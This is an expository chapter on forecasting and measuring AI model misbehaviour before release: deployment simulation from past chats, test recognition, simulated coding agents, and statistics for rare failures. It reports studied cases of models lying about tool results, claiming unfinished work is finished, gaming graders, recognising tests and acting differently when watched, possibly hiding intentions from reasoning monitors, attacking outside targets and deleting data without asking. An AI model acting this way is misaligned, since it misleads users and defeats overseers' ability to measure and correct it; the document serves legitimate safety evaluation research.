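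Amazon's participants had six hours to write a plan from scratch. Graders were told that a real attacker might have weeks or months, and that they should not penalise a brief plan if they were fairly sure its author could have added the detail. This makes the comparison fairer, but the score then depends partly on a grader's guess about what the participant would have done with more time.

A study also needs enough participants to establish a bound. None of the twelve biologists with Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol, but if each had a 22% chance of doing so, a group of twelve would still have no successes about 5% of the time. The average can hide what the most capable participants achieve, which matters because a single successful attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. In Anthropic's trial, the newer model cut the average number of critical failures by about a third, but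 the best protocol produced with each model had two critical failures.

Success among volunteers is easier to interpret than failure. If ordinary novices complete a realistic task with a model's help, attackers with more skill, more time and the same access can probably do so too. The volunteers' success rate is then a lower bound on those attackers' success rate, even if nobody knows how many such attackers there are.

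## Forecasting deployment from past user conversations

Nobody can sample future attackers, but a developer does have records of how millions of ordinary people used its last model. OpenAI uses these records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain the method and compare its forecasts with what several ChatGPT models went on to do. It has six steps:

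1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is called the prefix.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of known kinds.
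5. Have an AI grader check the replies for each kind on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
6. Freeze the forecasts and the grader's instructions. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated replies for hateful content, for example, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

As the first section mentioned, one objection to replaying old inputs is that what people type depends on the answer they have just received. Deployment simulation avoids part of this problem by stopping after one reply, so there is no need to guess the user's response. But the earlier replies in a prefix still come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

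### The last model's traffic as a sampling frame

In survey terms, the unit is a reply to a user's message, and the frame is the set of eligible messages people sent to the previous model in a given period. Every message in the frame has the same chance of selection, so this is a probability sample, unlike nearly all the task sets in earlier sections. But the target population is the replies the new model will give after release. Applying the result to them is a case of transport, and assumes that people will have much the same conversations with the new model.

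Because the unit is a message, someone who sends 100 messages a day counts 100 times as much as someone who sends one. The forecast therefore does not estimate the share of users who will encounter a failure.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They studied only the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason before answering. They also left out a lot of traffic, which limits what the forecasts can support:

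| Traffic left out | Claims the forecasts cannot support |
|---|---|
| Users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | Claims about all ChatGPT users |
| Temporary chats | Claims about conversations that people chose not to save |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Claims about use inside companies |
| The API, through which other companies build on the models | Claims about those companies' products |
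| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Claims about long tasks in which a model edits files and runs commands |
| Conversations with file attachments | Claims about work on users' own documents and images |

People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so a forecast for self-harm or sexual content could be wrong for ChatGPT as a whole even if it is right for the conversations in the sampling frame.

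The check after release cannot reveal such an error, because it leaves out the same traffic. Suppose the forecast and the real rate in eligible conversations are both 20 per 100,000, but a third of all replies are in excluded conversations, where the rate is 80. The overall rate is then ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 80 = 40 per 100,000, twice the forecast, but the check would show no error.

The check can also miss the grader's mistakes in the same way. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. For the misalignment categories, the grader reads the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) as well as its reply. A model that learned to hide its intentions in its chain of thought could lower both the forecast and the measured rate.

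### How the forecasts compared with the outcomes

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. Eleven involved disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine involved the model's conduct, such as lying about what its tools had returned.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, which consists of real prompts that earlier models handled badly and covers nine of the content categories. The other was to assume that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

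The first test was whether each method correctly predicted if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases and the nine content categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Extremism accounts for three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. No model gave an unsafe answer to any extremism prompt, so the test could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. When Williams and colleagues also counted smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation still did better, but the evidence is less decisive than the scores of 92% and 54% suggest.

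Predicting the rates themselves is harder. These are six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
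| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which GPT-5.2's record could not have shown. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. A simulation of 200,000 replies would contain about 3 cases at the forecast rate and 70 at the actual rate, so sampling error does not explain the gap. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected calculator hacking to almost disappear, but it more than tripled.

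Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would persist. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). The score depends on how probable each forecast makes the observed counts, so common kinds have more influence. The simulation's large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled its large gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

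OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) emphasises the cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, since these matter most for a release decision. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the previous rate in 8 of these 11 cases, but in only 3 of the other 9. Selecting these cases favours the simulation, because the previous rate is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of them. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change that much, so can't know which method to trust for each one.

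Two other statistics do little to distinguish the simulation from the previous rates. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts for three models. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×, meaning that half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous rates, and the median error is about 1.5× for both. Fabricated facts are around 100 times as common as some other kinds of misbehaviour in every model, so any method that reflects this difference will produce a high correlation.

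Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results above use the revised set, which the outcomes could not have influenced but which OpenAI did not have when it decided to release the model. The first set also failed to beat the previous rates.

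The revised set predicted rates significantly better than Challenging Prompts did (p = 0.006). But after seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected an error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates, and the evidence became borderline (p = 0.047). The team says this final result should not count as confirmatory. Challenging Prompts was also at a disadvantage because converting its scores into rates required fitting a line to only three earlier models per category.

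### Finding misbehaviour that nobody was looking for

The simulation can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that no one has yet identified. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and found that it would have caught the behaviour before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

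After GPT-5.4's release, researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. They had assumed that the search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, and very rarely fewer than ten times. If the assumption is right, the search can rule out new kinds of misbehaviour above that rate. The main evidence for the assumption is one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. Detecting much rarer failures requires other methods, which the next section covers.

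### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated conditions differ from those in ChatGPT, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own conversations after release. On these, the conversations are the right ones, so any difference from the real rate comes from the simulated conditions:

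environment factor = simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ actual rate

conversation factor = simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations

The product of the two factors is the forecast divided by the actual rate. Suppose the actual rate is 40 per 100,000, and the simulation gives 10 per 100,000 on GPT-5.4's conversations and 15 on GPT-5.2's. The environment factor is 10/40, or ¼, and the conversation factor is 15/10, or 1½, so the forecast is ⅜ of the actual rate. In this example, the change in conversations offsets part of the error from the environment.

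In survey terms, the environment factor is a measurement error, because the evaluator has the right units but records the wrong outcome. The conversation factor is a coverage error. It includes the effect of the old model's replies earlier in the conversation, but not the effect of the excluded traffic, which is missing from both sets.

The environment caused most of the largest misses. The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21, but without the environment's effect, no forecast for that model would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, which they say they have since fixed. Tools also cause errors, because a web search today may not return what it returned in March.

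OpenAI regards this as good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how people's conversations will change. The conversation factor was also small enough to remove much of the objection to replaying old inputs, at least for two similar models released a few months apart. It might be much larger for a model with new capabilities. A later section covers how use changes after a release.

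Choosing a more recent period might reduce the conversation factor further. Williams and colleagues used long periods, including nearly two months of traffic for GPT-5.2. They later found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week for the same model than between models. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions.

In the system card for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reduces the effect of the environment by simulating both Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the same prefixes and comparing the results. If the simulated conditions halve both models' rates, the ratio between them is still right. From these ratios, OpenAI forecast that Sol would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent its work about 30% less often. The ratios would be wrong if the conditions affected one model more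 than the other.

The card also shows how easily developers can lose the ability to check their forecasts. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. It said it would prioritize such comparisons for future system cards.

### Tests that models recognise

A model can notice differences between an evaluation and deployment even when the evaluation's tasks are realistic. To measure how recognisable several kinds of test were, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work, in a fresh session, and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched its reasoning for signs that it had thought about being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

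| Source of the conversation | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Tests for scheming check whether a model secretly pursues its own aims, and tests for reward hacking check whether it exploits flaws in how people score its work. GPT-5.2 usually recognised tests from obvious features of the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

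A model's ability to recognise tests creates a sampling problem. Its behaviour can depend on anything in its input, including signs that it is in a test, so conversations that look like tests and those that don't are two strata of the target population. Suppose a model deceives its user in 0.1% of conversations that look like tests and 2% of those that don't. If 5% of real conversations look like tests, the rate in deployment is 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9%. An evaluation made up entirely of recognisable tests will give a rate of about 0.1%, however many tasks it has. Reweighting can't correct this, because the evaluation contains no examples of the stratum that makes up 95% of deployment.

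The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI notes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that a model may behave carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. When the UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of the 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access. It often considered that the environment might not be real, sometimes after noticing genuine inaccuracies. The institute could not tell how much this affected the model's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones.

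A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In the capability tests, GPT-5.2 almost always identified the evaluation afterwards, but its reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. The 26.8% rate for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one dataset about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied more than half of the examples. Several of the other datasets had a rate of zero.

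Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to evaluate a nearly final version of Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### Simulating coding agents

Deployment simulation is much harder for an agent that acts on the world. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files, networks and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the evaluator wants to forecast.

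Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model play the part of the tools. They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex with GPT-5.4, and had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each. The model simulating the tools could consult four sources:

- the original conversation, including any tool failures that occurred in it
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
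- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only versions of network services

The realism test asked a judge based on GPT-5.4 to pick the real ending to a conversation from a pair, one real and one simulated. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra sources and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 redid the tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the original records.

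If a judge cannot tell the two endings apart, this shows only that the remaining differences are too subtle for that judge. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for both Sol and Astra. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one about 42% of the time, so it was right about 58% of the time, a little better than guessing.

The frame is also narrower than "coding agents" suggests, because it contains only OpenAI employees' tasks for which OpenAI could recover the state of the code. OpenAI warns that its simulations of internal traffic do not directly measure safety in external use. Employees may give an agent access to sensitive company systems of a kind few customers have, and customers will use agents with software and services that OpenAI does not use.

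Forecasts of internal use are useful because a developer's own staff are the first to use a new model. In the simulation of internal traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored Sol's real internal use. This is a useful check on the method for agents, although some of the prefixes came from an early version of Sol, which made the forecast easier.

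OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with both Astra and Sol. The monitor flagged serious misalignment in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Because these counts are small, the 95% interval for the reduction is wide, from about 30% to 70% if we treat the two counts as independent.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. The simulation had closely matched real traffic on this measure for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, but not for Astra in Codex. Some of the difference may arise because several older models produced the original records. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that openly stated suspicion does not explain Astra's better result. Suspicions that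 the model did not write down could still have had an effect, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

### What outsiders can do without private logs

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to the release of their anonymised conversations. As a sampling frame for today's use, WildChat is out of date and self-selected. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that two-thirds of a sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and that 3% consisted only of a greeting.

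Forecasting deployment behavior from WildChat conversations works better than one might expect. When Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on WildChat prefixes, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, a modest improvement over the 50% expected from guessing. Some forecasts were off by much more than the average. Across five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate.

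WildChat is weakest for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Errors for these six kinds were about 37 times as large as for the rest, because WildChat contains few conversations of the relevant type. It did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, even though nobody could have used that model in 2023. This is possible because the conversations only have to contain the requests that trigger a behaviour, such as sums.

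Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 3.6× to 4.0×. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the grader could no longer compare the model's answer with its reasoning.

Public data also make it possible to compare models from different companies, which cannot use each other's logs. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial tests of serious misalignment. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these 11 models were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97).

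The agreement is surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary conversations. One possible explanation is that everyday failures reveal a general tendency that also affects behaviour in high-stakes situations. Another is that Petri's overall scores also depend largely on everyday failures, such as made-up facts, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about serious misalignment. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. The ranking barely changed when they used OpenAI's o3 instead, but o3 could have the same bias.

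Outsiders can therefore use WildChat to compare models on ordinary conversation, but they have much weaker grounds for quoting a rate. We know how large the errors in WildChat forecasts are only because OpenAI compared the forecasts with its own logs. The errors may be larger for other companies' models, since WildChat's conversations come from ChatGPT users. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to publish the same comparison.

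Developers could also give outsiders controlled access to private data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety claims through deep but secure access, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential. An auditor with this access could draw the sample, regrade some replies, and check how the excluded traffic differs.

Anthropic has tried a more limited arrangement. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, it let outside researchers study their own questions using data on how people use Claude. Anthropic kept the raw conversations, ran the analyses on its own computers and reviewed every output. Researchers could use a similar arrangement to compare a developer's frozen forecast with the rates after release, but they would have to trust the developer's account of which conversations were in the data.

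## Failures too rare to appear in a test

The deployment simulations in the previous section replayed hundreds of thousands of conversations, but a widely used model can receive billions of messages a day. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 cases.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one such failure (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000). A billion conversations would contain about 100 such failures.

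### What zero failures can show

A test with no failures still limits how common the failure can be. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The final result is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, who may have seen no disasters with an operation only because they have rarely performed it. A surgeon with no deaths in 50 operations can rule out only a death rate above 6%.

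If a million random conversations contain no failures, the upper bound is 3 per million, which allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the evaluator would need three billion trials without a failure, which is more than the number of uses in the deployment.

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds as conservative estimates can backfire in further calculations. Suppose an evaluator checks a million conversations for 20 kinds of failure and finds none. The bound for each kind is 3 per million, so the 20 bounds add up to 60 per million. But the bound for all 20 kinds together is also 3 per million, because none of the million conversations contained any of them.

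The bound can also be too low. If the million messages came from 50,000 users and the failure affects only certain users, the sample contains 50,000 independent trials and the bound is 60 affected users per million. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles.

A test's upper bound on the failure rate applies only to the distribution the evaluator sampled. If no kind of conversation becomes more than ten times as common after release, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold. Someone searching for a failure can change the mix of conversations by far more than that. Suppose one phrase makes a model fail every time but appears by chance in only one in a billion conversations. A sample of a million will almost certainly miss it, yet anyone who finds the phrase can make the model fail at will. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*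 (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies rare outputs partly for this reason.

Finding a wording that makes a rare failure common may take little effort. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to get around any safeguards. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million attempts, but 19% of the time with the most effective rewording.

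### Oversampling and weighting back

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correct for this with weights, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does. Suppose a billion conversations contain 100 failures, and a filter flags a million of the conversations as risky, including 50 of the failures. An evaluator who reads a random 100,000 of the flagged conversations will find about five failures, each of which counts as ten. A simple random sample of 100,000 from the full billion would have a 1% chance of containing any failure.

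The 50 failures that the filter missed are harder to count. If the evaluator also reads 100,000 of the 999 million unflagged conversations, each one stands for 9,990. About 99.5% of such samples contain no unflagged failures, so the estimated total is about 50, half the true number. Most of the other samples contain one, which raises the estimate to about 10,000. A few extreme weights like these make any single estimate unreliable. Skalnes and Oberst (2026) likewise find in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* that simple random sampling can be more precise than weighted sampling when the weights come from a very bad predictor.

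Importance sampling applies this idea to the inputs a model receives or the outputs it generates. The evaluator draws cases from a distribution q that makes failures more common than they are under the real distribution p, then weights each case by the ratio of the two:

failure probability = average, over draws x from q, of p(x)/q(x) × (1 if x is a failure, 0 if not)

A failure that is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure.

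Wu and Hilton used importance sampling to search for rare inputs to very small language models. Using about 65,000 model calls for each, they estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and checked the results against more than four billion random samples. Importance sampling did better than simple random sampling, but it works only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets the search often finds none, and the estimate is then zero. An evaluator could mistake that zero for evidence of safety.

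Failures can also be rare because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question safely thousands of times before answering it harmfully. Angell and colleagues asked several small models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each.

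To estimate these probabilities, Angell and colleagues altered each model's activations to create an unsafe version, sampled replies from that version and reweighted them to reflect the original model. This method matched the results of plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of closed models usually lack.

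Extreme weights are a particular problem for long replies. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain that a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens (words or pieces of words). A 5% difference per token compounds to a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens. If the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the real model produces, most samples will miss that failure, and it will have an enormous weight in the few that include it.

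Yang and colleagues train the altered model to produce the failure while limiting how far it departs from the original. In the tests that were easiest to verify, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. The largest model they tested had about 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure.

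### Extrapolating from near misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately producing many severe failures can itself be dangerous. An evaluator can instead measure how close a model comes to failing and extrapolate. The statistics for this come from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to it shows the behaviour in question. They convert each probability p into a score:

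score = −log(−log p)

They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. If s(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then:

log(1/n) = a × s(n) + b, so s(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The method fits a line with coefficients a (negative) and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extends the line to the size of the deployment, and converts the result back to a probability.

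The straight line means that log(1/p) shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this continues, it will be about 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. In this example, if the worst query in a test of 1,000 causes harm once in 10,000 attempts, the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will cause harm about once in 60 attempts.

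Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast results for much larger sets. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or a keyword in it. For misaligned actions, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, power-seeking, along with many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions).

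The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
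| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but a few very bad forecasts raise it. Forecasts of the highest misuse probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for forecasts made with the bell curve. Forecasts that are too low matter most for safety because they make a model look safer than it is.

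In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error for the highest probability was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5.

These forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that users do not adapt to the model. The researchers extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. They think forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and their experiments do not show whether the line stays straight that far. The line also depends on only ten scores, however many queries the evaluator tests.

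Angell and colleagues extended the approach by estimating the probability of any harmful answer, rather than the probability of one specific sentence. Their forecasts for unseen queries were accurate, but the test was easy. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions into two sets, so nearly every question had rewordings in both. The set representing deployment was also only 2.3 times as large as the other.

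Schwarzer and Niekum ran a harder test on real user prompts from WildChat that had been marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They trace such errors to three causes. When the line uses ten scores, chance differences in which prompts enter the test usually make the forecast too high. Curvature in what should be a straight line can make the forecast too high or too low. The forecast is too low when deployment includes a dangerous kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the test. In one of their experiments, such prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. If the common prompts carry little information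 about the rare ones, a better forecasting formula will not help.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without one, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They have tested the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

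### The average user and the worst input

An evaluator who asks how often a model fails may want either of two estimands:

average failure rate = mean failure probability over the inputs people actually send

worst-case failure rate = highest failure probability over all the inputs someone could send

Suppose model A fails about once in 100,000 attempts, whatever the input. Model B fails only on one phrase, but it fails every time, and the phrase occurs by chance once in 100 million uses. In a billion ordinary uses, A fails about 10,000 times and B about ten. But B is much easier to attack, because an attacker who knows the phrase can make it fail on the first try, whereas making A fail takes about 100,000 attempts on average.

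Jones and colleagues' highest elicitation probability falls between the two estimands. It describes the worst of n randomly drawn queries, but someone who keeps adjusting a query may find a much worse one.

The average failure rate is the right measure for questions about ordinary use, such as which of two versions makes up fewer facts or how many complaints a company should expect. Multiplying it by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures. The average can also be right for catastrophic accidents, if nobody is trying to cause them. If a coding agent wrongly deletes a company's database once in 10 million tasks, the chance of at least one such deletion in 10 million independent tasks is about 63%. A developer can use that figure to decide whether to require human approval for deletions.

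Decisions about deliberate misuse require evidence about the worst case. A developer deciding whether its safeguards would stop someone from getting help with a weapon learns little from a low average failure rate, because that person will not send a random query. The developer needs to search deliberately for failures, as in red-teaming. An elaborate search can also find failures that would almost never occur in ordinary use, which may justify a stronger safeguard against attackers without being a reason to withdraw the product from ordinary users.

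An average can also hide failures that ordinary users would meet. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all 34 models got the same question wrong in a 200-question medical benchmark, and 33 of them made a high-risk error on it. That question is 0.5% of the benchmark, so it barely affects a model's average score. A hospital deciding which questions a model may answer without a doctor's review needs the failure rate for each kind of question. Relying on agreement among several models would not protect its patients here, because the models tended to fail on the same questions.

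## Why a deployed model's users are not a fixed population

The average failure rate in the previous section depends on the inputs people send, and those inputs change after a model's release. The statistician W. Edwards Deming described the general problem in a 1953 paper. According to the Deming Cooperative's synopsis, the paper shows what goes wrong when people confuse two uses of data, which he called enumerative and analytic.

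### Describing a list or predicting a process

An enumerative study estimates something about the units in an existing frame to guide action on those units. Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, gives the example of a buyer who tests samples from a shipload of ore to decide how much to pay for it. An analytic study guides action on the process that produced the units. Researchers comparing two varieties of wheat, for instance, want to know about future harvests, not the one they have just weighed.

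Deming tells the two apart by asking whether examining every unit in the frame would settle the question. It would for the ore, apart from errors in the assay, but not for the wheat, because next year's weather and soil may differ. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a review in Statistics Canada's journal, notes that social scientists have used survey samples for this broader kind of question from the beginning. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) classes most machine learning as analytic too, because it is meant to predict units that nobody has observed yet.

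The decision to release an AI model is analytic. Deming (1941) used a classroom quiz to show that people collect data in order to act. The teacher wants to know whether the pupils can go on to more advanced work. Similarly, a developer evaluates a new model to decide whether to release it or keep the old one. Either choice could turn out to be a mistake, depending on conversations that have not taken place yet. Nobody can list those conversations, so the developer cannot draw a random sample of them.

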